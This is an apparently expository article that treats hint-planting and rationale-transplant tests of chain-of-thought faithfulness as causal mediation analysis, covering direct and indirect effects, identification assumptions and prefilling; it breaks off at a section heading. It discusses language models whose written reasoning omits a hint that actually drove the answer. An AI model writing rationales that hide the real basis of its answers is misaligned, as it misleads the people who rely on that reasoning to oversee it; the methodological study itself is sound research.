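# What counterfactual tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness identify, analysed as causal mediation

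## Rationales, planted features and the idea of mediation

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a large language model writes before it gives its final answer. Given a multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, a model will typically write several paragraphs recalling facts and ruling out options before it names one. Early users prompted models to do this, but developers now train models to reason at length by default. Because the text is in ordinary language that people can read, researchers and AI companies hope to use it as a record of why a model answered as it did. It can serve as such a record only to the extent that it matches whatever actually produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

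Researchers test chain-of-thought faithfulness mostly by experiment. They plant a feature in the prompt, such as a hint that names an answer, or edit the reasoning, and then check whether the answer changes. These experiments measure causal effects. Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that deals with causes acting through an intermediate step, defines these effects exactly. Here the candidate intermediate step is the reasoning text as a whole, called the *rationale*.

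### From prompt to rationale to answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on all the text so far, samples one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) maps the logical links between the steps of a rationale. It relies on the order of generation to rule out circular links, because a step can build on the prompt and earlier steps but not on later ones.

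Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the process as two draws. The model first draws a rationale from a distribution that depends on the prompt, then draws an answer from a distribution that depends on both the prompt and the rationale. The prompt is therefore still part of the input when the model answers, and nothing in the set-up forces the model to use the rationale. It may instead base its answer directly on something in the prompt.

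### Faithful and plausible

The usual definition of faithfulness is older than chain-of-thought prompting. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which covers explanations of language-processing systems in general, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two properties that other researchers had conflated. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people. Their example of why the difference matters is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who assumes the explanation gives the program's real grounds. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about those grounds, the judge is worse off than with no explanation.

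Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that nobody can check faithfulness by reading an explanation and judging its quality. A person who could do that would already have to know how the model works, and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights because they could tell from them which outputs were correct, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system produced its output. This is largely why tests of rationales are experiments rather than reviews by expert readers.

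In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will find an input for which it departs from what the model did. They wanted instead to measure the degree of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space.

They left open what a model's "reasoning process" is. Recent work on training models to reason faithfully has filled this gap with a causal criterion. *CASE* (2026) counts a model's decision process as faithful if the instruction influences the final answer only through the chain of thought. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly distinguishes a mediated path, from prompt to reasoning to answer, from a "shortcut" that bypasses the reasoning.

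This criterion is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's in one way and looser in another. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option C. The model writes three paragraphs arguing for C without mentioning the professor, then answers C because of those paragraphs. All of the remark's influence went through the rationale, so the causal criterion is satisfied, but the paragraphs would mislead a reader about why the model chose C. Zaman and Srivastava would call such a rationale incomplete, not unfaithful, because a short linear text has to leave out most of a large distributed computation. That is a fair defence of most omissions, but a weaker one when the omitted factor decided the answer. It seems clearer to keep the word *faithful* for Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and to use the causal-inference term *complete mediation* for the claim that all the influence passed through the text.

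### Two families of test

In the first family, the researcher plants a feature in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava give a typical procedure. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, pick at random an option it did not choose, and ask again with a feature that points to that option. The feature may be a sentence attributing the answer to a Stanford professor, a piece of metadata in a tag, or black squares that mark the correct option in a few worked examples and the randomly picked option in the question itself. If the model now gives the answer that the feature points to, this is a *switched answer*, and a second language model, the judge, checks the rationale. The test scores the rationale as faithful only if the judge finds that it acknowledges the feature. The test excludes questions without a switched answer.

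The other family of tests changes the rationale and leaves the prompt alone. The researcher lets the model write its reasoning, then cuts it short, inserts a mistake, or replaces it, and has the model answer from the original prompt followed by the altered text. Zaman and Srivastava use a version that replaces the entire rationale with a single "...". If the answer stays the same, researchers infer that the rationale did not affect it, and if the answer changes, that it did. These tests do not require a hint. In a related test, the *transplant*, the researcher replaces the rationale with one that the model wrote under a different prompt, such as the same question without the hint.

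### The causal graph

X is the feature, coded 1 when it is in the prompt and 0 when it is not. R is the rationale. Y is the answer, coded 1 when it is the one the feature points to and 0 otherwise. The question stays the same throughout.

The causal graph then has three arrows. An arrow runs from X to R because the model reads the prompt as it writes the rationale. Arrows also run from R to Y and from X directly to Y, because both the rationale and the prompt are part of the input when the model answers. The path from X through R to Y is the indirect or mediated path, which makes R a *mediator*, and the arrow from X to Y is the direct path. A planted hint can change the answer through either path or both.

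*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to draw this graph for language models, with the whole problem in place of the feature. Paul and colleagues took a question such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, replaced Vulcan with Neptune, had a model reason about each version, and paired each question with each set of reasoning steps. Changing the whole question changes which answer is correct, so they compared accuracies. A planted hint is a smaller change that leaves the correct answer the same, so Y=1 refers to the same option in every condition.

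The *mention*, V, is the judge's verdict on whether the rationale acknowledges the feature. The judge computes V from the rationale, R, so there is an arrow from R to V but none from V to the model's answer, Y. A stricter judge would change many verdicts but none of the model's answers. The mention is therefore a measurement of the mediator, not the mediator itself.

Rationales with the same verdict can have different causal roles. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a model that changes its answer to match a misleading hint while its rationale stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. In that case V=0 and the influence took the direct path. V is also 0 in the case of the professor and option C, but there the influence went through the text. V=1 does not identify the path either, because a rationale can mention the professor's opinion, reject it and argue for B, and the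 model can still answer C.

### Potential outcomes and the effects

Measuring how much of a hint's influence took each path requires notation for runs that do not happen on their own. R(x) is the rationale that the model would write if the feature were set to x, and Y(x, r) is the answer it would give if the feature were set to x and the rationale to the text r. Combining them gives Y(x, R(x′)), the answer under prompt x after the rationale that the model would have written under prompt x′. These hypothetical quantities are called *potential outcomes*, and the notation follows *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025), a lecture for economists. When x and x′ are the same, Y(x, R(x′)) is the answer from an ordinary run. When they differ, the run combines a prompt that has the hint with the rationale the model would have written without it, or the other way round.

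The ideas come from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, sought to separate the direct effect of an exposure on a disease from the effect relayed through an intermediate variable, and distinguished "pure" and "total" versions of each. They also showed that even a trial that gives each patient both exposures in random order cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined the effects in the nested form above and worked out conditions under which data can identify them. According to Pearl (2014), *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, researchers treated these effects as having no empirical content in the nine years between the two papers.

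In the formulas below, E is the average over questions and over the model's random sampling of tokens. Since Y is either 0 or 1, each average is the probability that the model gives the answer the feature points to.

The **total effect** compares ordinary runs with and without the feature, and lets everything downstream follow:

TE = E[Y(1, R(1))] − E[Y(0, R(0))]

The **controlled direct effect** compares the two prompts while the same chosen text r stands in for the rationale in both:

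CDE(r) = E[Y(1, r)] − E[Y(0, r)]

The effect of a hint on the answer, with the rationale held fixed at r, can be different for every r. A hint has little effect if the rationale proves option B, but a much larger one if the rationale ends by calling B and C equally defensible.

The **natural direct effect** also compares the two prompts, but keeps for each question the rationale that the model would have written without the feature:

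NDE = E[Y(1, R(0))] − E[Y(0, R(0))]

Pearl illustrates the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a drug that works only when taken with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The natural direct effect is zero, because aspirin is held at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none, and the drug does nothing without it. If aspirin is instead fixed at a given dose in both conditions, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero.

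A **natural indirect effect** holds the prompt still and changes the rationale from the one written without the feature to the one written with it. There are two, because the prompt can be held in either state. With no feature in the prompt, the result is the *pure* indirect effect:

PIE = E[Y(0, R(1))] − E[Y(0, R(0))]

With the feature in the prompt, it is the *total* indirect effect:

TIE = E[Y(1, R(1))] − E[Y(1, R(0))]

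Controlled direct effects have no controlled indirect counterpart. Fixing the rationale blocks the mediated path, but, as Pearl points out, no variable can be fixed to block the direct arrow from X to Y while leaving the other paths intact. Measuring the indirect effects therefore requires the hybrid runs.

Pearl defended the natural effects as answers to practical questions about disabling a path. For example, if a law keeps employers from learning an applicant's sex, any sex difference that remains in hiring comes through qualifications, and an indirect effect predicts its size. With a language model, an experimenter can similarly delete the hint after the model has written its rationale and before it answers. The hint's remaining influence is the pure indirect effect. The experimenter can instead keep the hint and replace the rationale with one written without the hint. The influence lost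 is then the total indirect effect, and the influence that remains is the natural direct effect.

### An example with four numbers

The table shows how likely a hypothetical model is to give the wrong option named by a hint as its final answer, for each pairing of prompt and rationale.

| | Rationale written without the hint | Rationale written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the hint** | 0.20 | 0.50 |
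| **Prompt with the hint** | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The ordinary runs are at the top left and bottom right, and the hybrids are the other two. The effects are differences between cells:

- total effect: 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60
- natural direct effect: 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15
- total indirect effect: 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45
- pure indirect effect: 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30

The natural direct effect and the total indirect effect always add up to the total effect, here 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.60, because the first goes down the left column of the table and the second continues across the bottom row. The natural direct effect as defined here is a "pure" effect, because each of its terms uses the rationale from the world without the hint. The sum of the natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect is only 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45, which is 0.15 less than the total effect.

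The missing 0.15 is the interaction between prompt and rationale. Changing the rationale raises the probability by 0.30 when the hint is absent from the prompt and by 0.45 when it is present, a difference of (0.80 − 0.35) − (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.15. This part of the effect occurs only when the prompt contains the hint and the rationale is the hint-influenced one, so it belongs to neither path alone.

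Whether to count it in the direct or the indirect effect is a choice. Moving across the top row and then down the right column gives a pure indirect effect of 0.30 and a direct effect of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, which *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* lists as the total natural direct effect. Chetty and Imai also give a version that averages the two routes, here 0.375 indirect and 0.225 direct. The share of the hint's effect that went through the rationale can therefore be correctly reported as 75 per cent, 50 per cent or 62.5 per cent, from the same model and the same four numbers.

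Pearl's 2014 review offers an interpretation that makes the choice less arbitrary. The total effect minus the natural direct effect, 0.45 here, is the part of the response *owed to* mediation, since it would vanish if the mediator could not respond. The pure indirect effect, 0.30, is the part that mediation *explains* by itself. The two can differ by a much larger factor. In Pearl's example, a training programme raises the share of students who pass an exam by 46 percentage points, partly by getting them to do more homework. About 30 per cent of the gain is owed to the extra homework, but extra homework without the programme would explain less than 8 per cent of it.

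In the extreme case, the whole effect comes from the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work without the other, so both pure effects are zero even though the patient recovers.

Direct and indirect effects can also cancel. Chetty and Imai describe a study of Taiwanese families in which a younger brother draws resources away from the eldest daughter, but families with a son stop having children sooner, which leaves more for her. A hint's effects could cancel in the same way if it directly pushes the model towards answering C but also leads the model to write a rationale for why the professor is mistaken. The total effect might then be close to zero even though the hint affects the answer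 through both paths, and a test that keeps only switched answers would discard most of the evidence.

The four numbers do not determine the controlled direct effects, because each is an average over many different rationales. Suppose half of the rationales written without the hint firmly support another option, and after reading them the model never picks the hinted option, whether or not the prompt contains the hint. The other half are inconclusive, and after these the model picks the hinted option with probability 0.40 without the hint and 0.70 with it. The averages are 0.20 and 0.35, as in the left column. The controlled direct effect is zero for a firm rationale and 0.30 for an inconclusive one, and the natural direct effect of 0.15 is the mean of the two. Complete mediation requires the controlled direct effect to be zero for every rationale, so it does not hold for this model. Even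 a natural direct effect of zero would not establish complete mediation, as the example of the aspirin patient shows.

### Estimand, estimator and identification

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that researchers want to learn, and an *estimator* is a procedure that approximates it from data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, urge researchers who study the insides of language models to name the estimand first. Otherwise, they argue, a word such as "mechanism" stands for different quantities in different papers, and nobody can compare the results. "Faithfulness" also stands for different quantities. Complete mediation is a claim about direct effects of the feature. Replacing a rationale with an ellipsis measures an effect of the rationale under a single prompt. The planted-feature test measures how often V=1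 among switched answers, which is not one of the effects defined above.

In the example, the natural direct effect is an estimand. One estimator of it uses 500 questions. For each question, the model writes a rationale without the hint, then answers the hinted prompt with that rationale placed after it. The estimate is the share of hinted answers in these runs minus the share in ordinary runs without the hint. It should be near 0.15, and nearer with 5,000 questions.

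*Identification* is different from precision. An estimand is identified when the available data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. A researcher might add the hint to randomly chosen runs and record whether the model gives the hinted answer, but never build a hybrid. With enough runs, the researcher could estimate the 0.20 and the 0.80, and therefore the total effect, as precisely as needed. Those two numbers don't constrain the cell that holds 0.35, which could be anything between 0 and 1. The natural direct effect could therefore be anything between −0.20 and 0.80, and more runs of the same kind would not narrow that range.

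Robins and Greenland faced this problem with patients, whose histories nobody can rerun. Language models are easier to study because each run can start with no trace of the previous one. A researcher can therefore ask the same question with and without the hint, and place either rationale after either prompt. Interpreting the result as a natural effect still requires assumptions.

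## What must hold before a mediated effect can be computed

The natural effects all depend on hybrid runs. Epidemiologists can't observe a hybrid in a patient, so they infer its outcome from people who each received one treatment. This inference is sound only under several assumptions. The assumption that epidemiologists trust least holds by construction for a language model, provided that the mediator is the whole rationale.

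### Confounders, consistency and overlap

Most of the assumptions concern confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them vary together even when neither affects the other. SAS's *Causal Mediation Effects*, part of the manual for a statistics package, lists four conditions from work by Valeri and VanderWeele. The conditions refer to a treatment, a mediator and an outcome. For a planted hint, these are the feature, the rationale and the answer. Pearl's training programme, which raises exam results partly by getting students to do more homework, can illustrate the conditions.

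The treatment and the outcome must have no unmeasured common cause. If students choose whether to join the programme, keen students will join more often, and many of them would have passed anyway. The treatment and the mediator must have no unmeasured common cause either. Pearl mentions students with good conditions for studying at home, who may both be more likely to join and find it easier to do homework.

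A lottery for places on the programme solves both problems, but it does not remove common causes of the mediator and the outcome. For example, intelligence may affect both how much homework a student does and the student's exam score. Anyone who compares students who did a lot of homework with students who did little will then attribute some of the effect of intelligence to the homework. Pearl notes that Baron and Kenny's influential 1986 article on testing for mediation did not mention this kind of confounder, and that most researchers in psychology and the social sciences went on to ignore it.

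The fourth condition is that the treatment must not affect any confounder of the mediator and the outcome. When the treatment is a planted feature, a confounder that it affects is called a *feature-induced confounder*. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes a trial that invited 1,249 job seekers to workshops on job-search skills and sent 552 others a booklet of tips. The researchers expected the workshops to reduce depression both by strengthening people's sense of mastery and by getting them back to work. If re-employment is the mediator, sense of mastery may break the condition, because the workshops change it and it may both help someone find a job and improve their mood directly.

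According to SAS, the controlled direct effect requires only that there be no unmeasured confounders of treatment and outcome or of mediator and outcome. The natural effects require all four conditions.

Two further assumptions are easy to overlook. *Consistency* means that setting the mediator to a value has the same result as the mediator reaching that value naturally. If two hours of homework under a teacher's supervision helps a student less than two hours of voluntary homework, an experiment that imposes homework doesn't measure the effect of voluntary homework. *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) calls a similar condition "no manipulation effect". *Overlap* means that every relevant value of the mediator has some chance of occurring under each treatment. If no student outside the programme does ten hours of homework a week, those students' exam results can't show what ten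 hours would achieve without the programme.

### Why epidemiologists distrust cross-world independence

These conditions do not suffice for the natural effects. Researchers usually add *cross-world independence*. In the notation for language models, with ⊥ for "is independent of", it is:

Y(x, r) ⊥ R(x′) for every r

For a patient, cross-world independence means that knowing the value the mediator would take under one treatment does not help predict how the patient would fare under the other treatment with the mediator set to some fixed value. We cannot observe both quantities, because each patient receives only one of the treatments.

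Cross-world independence can fail even without a feature-induced confounder, although researchers often equate the assumption with the absence of one. Andrews and Didelez (2020) showed this in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, using an example in which knee replacement affects quality of life partly through walking speed. In the example, a gene damages natural knee joints, so it slows people who have not had the operation but has no effect on an artificial joint. The same gene makes surgical scars heal badly, which lowers quality of life only for people who have had the operation. The gene is not an ordinary confounder, because it does not affect both walking speed and quality of life by separate routes in either world. But the people who would walk slowly without surgery are also the people whose scars would heal badly with it, so cross-world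 independence fails.

Andrews and Didelez simulated this situation under 327,680 combinations of parameter values. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error from wrongly assuming independence never exceeded about 0.04. That error is small in absolute terms but can be most of the effect. In one case, a natural direct effect of −0.055 was calculated as −0.017.

Chetty and Imai point out that randomising the mediator as well as the treatment identifies the controlled direct effects but not the natural ones. Suppose a trial on people produced the same numbers as the earlier example with firm and inconclusive rationales. Half the people would have the "inconclusive" value of the mediator if untreated. Treated people respond 70 per cent of the time when the experimenter sets the mediator to that value, and never when it is set to "firm". The hybrid probability is the share of people who would have the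 inconclusive value if untreated *and* would respond to treatment with it. These two groups, 50 and 70 per cent of the population, must overlap by at least 20 per cent of the population and can overlap by as much as 50. After subtracting the untreated response rate of 0.20, the natural direct effect could be anything from 0 to 0.30. Assuming independence gives an overlap of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and an effect of 0.15, but the trial provides no evidence for that assumption.

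Checking the assumption would require observing the same person under both treatments. Andrews and Didelez cite Robins and Greenland's condition for this, a crossover trial without carryover effects, in which the person returns fully to their earlier state before the second treatment. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) describes a crossover design in which the experimenter gives one treatment and records the mediator, then switches the treatment while holding the mediator at the recorded value. The experimenter can then observe the hybrid outcome directly. The design works only if the first round has no effect on the second, which is rarely believable for people, because they remember, heal and age.

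Statisticians disagree about how to handle the untestable assumptions behind natural effects. Pearl accepts that they are untestable, but argues that they are meaningful and not very different from the no-common-cause assumptions that researchers make routinely. In a comment printed with his paper, Imai, Keele, Tingley and Yamamoto recommended calculating how badly an assumption would have to fail before a study's conclusion reversed. Andrews and Didelez also recommend reporting the full range of values that the data allow without cross-world independence, and *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) derives such ranges for several settings. Others avoid the question by using a framework for causal inference, described by Didelez (2026), that is based on indicators of which intervention is in force and cannot express cross-world quantities.

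### The mediation formula for a language model

The conditions for computing a mediated effect are much easier to meet with a language model, because researchers know how it generates text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes generation as a causal model. At each step, a sampler combines the network's probabilities for the next token with a random noise value, drawn independently each time, and returns one token. Replacing some of the text is an intervention in the technical sense, because the model generates all later tokens from the edited text.

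The mediation formula follows from five premises:

- The weights and sampling settings are the same in every run, and nothing carries over from one run to another.
- The probabilities for the next token depend only on the tokens before it.
- The noise for each token is independent of the noise for every other token.
- The rationale R includes all the text between the prompt and the answer.
- A rationale that the researcher pastes in reaches the network as the same tokens, in the same place, as one that the model has just written.

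Take a single question. Let U_R be the noise that the sampler uses while the model writes the rationale, and U_Y the noise it uses for the answer. Under the premises, R(x′) is a function of x′ and U_R only, and Y(x, r) is a function of x, r and U_Y only. Then:

E[Y(x, R(x′))] = Σ_r P(Y(x, r) = 1 and R(x′) = r)

= Σ_r P(Y(x, r) = 1) P(R(x′) = r)

= Σ_r P(Y = 1 | x, r) P(r | x′)

The first line splits the average according to which rationale the model writes under x′. The second line replaces a joint probability with the product of the two events' probabilities. This is the step that requires cross-world independence, which holds here because U_R and U_Y are independent. The third line replaces the potential outcomes with probabilities that we can obtain by running the model. P(r | x′) is the probability that it writes r when given prompt x′, and P(Y = 1 | x, r) is the probability that it gives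 the hinted answer when r follows prompt x.

Epidemiologists use the same formula, but they have to assume the second line as a claim about biology, and a hidden gene can make it false. This is the hardest assumption to defend in medicine. It holds by construction for a language model because of how the sampler works.

For the example with firm and inconclusive rationales, the sum is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35, and the range from 0 to 0.30 for the natural direct effect shrinks to the single value 0.15.

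A researcher can estimate the sum over all possible rationales from the share of hinted answers across many hybrid runs. The researcher builds each hybrid by *prefilling*, which means putting text into the model's own turn before it continues. With one run on each of 500 questions, the standard error of an estimate near 0.35 is about 0.02. Zaman and Srivastava avoid some of this sampling error by recording the probability the model assigns to the hinted option instead of sampling an answer.

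This procedure is the crossover design, without the carryover, because the second run has no memory of the first.

The result also does not depend on the details of the sampler. Chatzi and colleagues point out that many samplers can produce the same token probabilities but differ in what a particular run would have output if its input had been different. The mediation formula contains only probabilities, so its value is the same for all such samplers. Joshi and colleagues warn that evidence from interventions does not in general support counterfactual claims, which concern what would have happened in the same instance. A natural effect is counterfactual by definition, but the derivation reduces its average to quantities that interventions can measure. The derivation does not show what any one run would have output, which still depends on the sampler.

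### Checking the premises in practice

When researchers plant a feature, they decide which prompts contain it, so the feature has no common cause with the rationale or the answer. This would not be true of hints collected from real conversations. Users who state an opinion are often right, and the model might have given the same answer without seeing it. They may also write longer and more careful prompts, which could lead to different rationales.

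The question is a common cause of the rationale and the answer. This does not bias the estimated effect as long as both halves of each hybrid come from the same question and results are averaged over questions only afterwards. Pooling questions first would pair questions about history with rationales about chemistry.

An outside service can introduce a less visible confounder. Suppose a provider sends half of requests to an older version of its model, which produces more cautious rationales and follows hints less often. In an ordinary run, one version produces both the rationale and the answer, but a hybrid may combine a rationale from one version with an answer from the other. The version is then an unmeasured common cause of the mediator and the answer, and it violates the premise that the weights stay the same.

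The noise can also fail to be fresh if a researcher reuses a random seed, because the sampler then repeats the same sequence of noise values. If the run that writes the rationale and the run that gives the answer share a seed, the noise that picked the rationale's first token may also pick the answer. A different seed for each run avoids this. A model that always chooses the most probable token uses no noise, so the independence step holds trivially and the sum has a single term.

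Consistency requires the pasted rationale to be the same input as the original. Pasting it into the user's message would break consistency, because the model would read it as something the user had said. Leaving out the marker that ends the reasoning would also break it, since the model might go on reasoning and add text that the researcher did not hold fixed. Converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens even when the words look identical, so it is safer to copy the tokens themselves.

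### When the mediator is only part of the text

Researchers often want to study only part of the rationale, such as the third step of an argument. The derivation does not apply to these narrower mediators. In this example, the text before the third step is a feature-induced confounder, because the hint can change that text and the text affects both the third step and the answer.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when this kind of structure prevents identification. In their example, AZT, a harsh AIDS drug, can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and everything except the headaches affects survival directly. To find how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it, a researcher would have to set pneumonia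 to its value without AZT when it determines the antibiotics, and to its value with AZT when it affects survival directly. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl call a variable in this position a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their testimony. They proved that when there is a recanting witness, even data from every possible experiment cannot identify the effect.

Their proof uses two causal models that agree on every experiment but differ in the effect. It can be adapted to a two-step rationale. The first step, the opening, leans towards option C with probability 1/3 without the hint and 2/3 with it. The second step always leans the same way. The model answers C only if both steps lean towards C, and the prompt has no further influence. The table gives the opening's leaning for two hypothetical samplers, each with three equally likely noise values.

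| Noise value | Sampler A, no hint | Sampler A, hint | Sampler B, no hint | Sampler B, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | other | C | C |
| 2 | other | C | other | C |
| 3 | other | C | other | other |

The samplers produce each opening equally often under each prompt, so no run or intervention on the text can distinguish them. If the second step is the mediator, the hybrid keeps the opening written with the hint but uses the second step that would have followed without the hint. The answer is C only if the opening leans towards C both with and without the hint, which happens never with sampler A and a third of the time with sampler B. The total effect is 1/3 for both samplers. It splits into a natural direct effect of −1/3 and a total indirect effect of 2/3 with sampler A, and into 0 and 1/3 respectively with sampler B.

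Someone with the sampler's code could find out which set of numbers applies. But the answer would depend on a programming detail that doesn't affect how often the model writes any given text, so it is hard to see why a researcher studying faithfulness would want it.

Copying the second step from a separate run without the hint gives a different number again. The hinted opening and the copied step are independent, so the probability that both lean towards C is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 for either sampler. This experiment is legitimate, but it estimates an interventional effect rather than the natural effect.

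Avin and colleagues also showed that, in a model without hidden common causes, an effect along selected paths is identifiable if the researcher can define it by blocking only arrows that leave the treatment. The path from AZT through headaches and painkillers meets this condition. For a language model, blocking such an arrow means hiding the hint while the model writes a particular part of the text. A researcher could have the model write the first two steps without the hint, add the hint to the prompt for the third, then remove it for the rest. Each step then has only one version, and every later token is conditioned on it. Comparing this run with one that never includes the hint gives the effect of having the hint in the prompt during the third step.

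The same difficulty arises when the mediator is an argument's content rather than its exact wording. A hint may change the argument and also make its wording more confident. The wording is then a feature-induced confounder if its confidence affects both how the argument develops and which answer the model gives.

The mention, V, has other problems besides having no effect on the answer. The only way to set V to 1 is to choose a text that acknowledges the hint, and many such texts would lead to different answers, so consistency fails. Overlap usually fails too, because without a professor's opinion in the prompt, a rationale has nothing to acknowledge and V=1 almost never occurs. The hint also changes other parts of the rationale that affect both the mention and the answer. A regression that treats V as the mediator will still produce a number called an indirect effect, but it is not the effect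 of any change to V.

### Activations belong to the direct path

Activations are the numbers a network computes at each token position. In the rationale, they depend on the prompt and all the text so far, and they influence both the next token and the final answer. They therefore look like a feature-induced confounder on the causal graph, even when the mediator is the whole text.

The activations do not invalidate the derivation, because they are completely determined by the prompt and the text so far. Andrews and Didelez describe a similar exception in medicine, where an induced confounder does not prevent identification if its value under one treatment determines its value under the other.

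Because the mediator is the text, any influence the hint has through the network's activations on the rationale counts as direct. In a hybrid that combines a prompt containing the hint with a rationale written without it, the network processes the same words as before, but the hint changes the activations. A natural direct effect of 0.15 could therefore include a good deal of unstated computation spread across the rationale, as well as any influence that passes straight from the hint to the answer.

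There is some evidence that activations at these positions carry information about hints. Zaman and Srivastava applied the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into the tokens they most resemble, to rationales with no words from the hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the output near the word "answer", near transitions such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. It is therefore risky to assume that a rationale's positions contain only what its words express, although this result does not establish that the activations affected the answer.

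A researcher can choose activations instead of the text as the mediator, and influence that was direct when the mediator was the text can then become indirect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network and its inputs as a causal model in which the activations are the variables. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) measures natural indirect effects through activations by copying an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Transplanting text, by contrast, requires the network to recompute the activations, but programs often store them to save time. If a program reuses the activations from the run without the hint, it holds fixed both the words and the computation behind them, and so estimates a different effect.

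### Text the model would not have written

A network can assign probabilities to the next token after any text, so prefilling always produces an answer, even if the model might never have written that text itself. Basic sampling gives every token some chance. But Chatzi and colleagues note that in practice many systems use top-k or top-p sampling, which gives all but the most probable tokens a probability of zero. A rationale written without the hint may then be impossible with the hint in the prompt, which violates overlap.

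How much overlap matters depends on the method. Chetty and Imai list a formula that needs no hybrid answers. It weights each answer from ordinary runs with the hint by the rationale's probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. The formula fails without overlap, and works badly for long rationales even with overlap. If each of 500 tokens is 2 per cent less probable without the hint, the whole rationale is about 24,000 times less probable. A few runs with large weights would then dominate the estimate. Prefilling avoids the weights and can still return an answer when overlap fails.

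The model's answer may be hard to interpret when the rationale refers to something missing from the prompt. For example, a rationale might begin "As the professor suggests" after a prompt that mentions no professor. The formula for the pure indirect effect includes pairings of this kind. The answer might reflect the argument in the rationale or a reaction to the missing professor. The natural direct effect and the total indirect effect instead pair a prompt that contains the hint with a rationale that doesn't mention it. This pairing is usually less strange, because models often write such rationales anyway. That is a practical reason to prefer these two effects when hints tend to appear in the rationale. Whether unfamiliar text makes a model process its input differently is a separate empirical question.

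### Closed models

All of this assumes the researcher can see and replace the rationale. Some providers hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, and some do not allow prefilling. The derivation may still hold for such a model, since hiding the rationale does not change how the model generated it. But an outside researcher cannot sample either factor in the mediation formula.

A summary cannot stand in for the rationale, because the answer depends on the rationale itself and the summary, like the mention, is only a measurement of it. Pasting the summary back into the model would test the effect of a different text. If the provider shows the full rationale but forbids prefilling, the researcher can sample from P(r | x′) but cannot estimate P(Y = 1 | x, r), since the model will almost never write exactly the same long text under the other prompt. In most cases the researcher can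 estimate the total effect, but only the provider can divide it into direct and indirect parts.

The table applies when the researcher chooses which prompts contain the feature and compares runs on the same question. With the closed model in the last column, the researcher cannot see the rationale or use prefilling.

| Assumption | Whole text, open model | One step | Mention (V) | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
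| No feature-answer confounding | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds if the provider uses the same model for both prompts |
| No feature-mediator confounding | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds on the same condition |
| No mediator-answer confounding | Holds with fresh noise and fixed weights | Fails unless the analysis accounts for earlier text | Fails, because the rest of the text affects both | Plausible for the hidden text, but outsiders cannot check it |
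| No feature-induced confounder | Holds in effect, because activations have no noise of their own | Fails, because the hint changes earlier text | Fails, because the hint changes the rest of the text | Plausible for the hidden text; fails for a summary |
| Consistency | Holds if the tokens and their position match | Holds for exact wording, but not for "content" | Fails, because many texts share a verdict | Outsiders cannot set the text |
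| Overlap | Holds with full sampling; can fail with top-k or top-p | As for the whole text | Usually fails, because V=1 is rare without the feature | Outsiders cannot check it |
| Cross-world independence | Holds by construction | Fails in general | Fails in general | Plausible for the hidden text, but outsiders cannot use it |
| **Can the researcher compute natural effects?** | Yes, by prefilling | No, though other effects of the step are available | No | No, only the total effect |

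## Tests that plant a feature and check whether the rationale mentions it

Most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful rest on the planted-feature test. It needs no hybrid runs, so it works on any model that shows its reasoning, even one that does not allow prefilling. However, one cannot tell from the percentage it produces whether a hint affected the answer through the rationale or bypassed it.

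### How the test works

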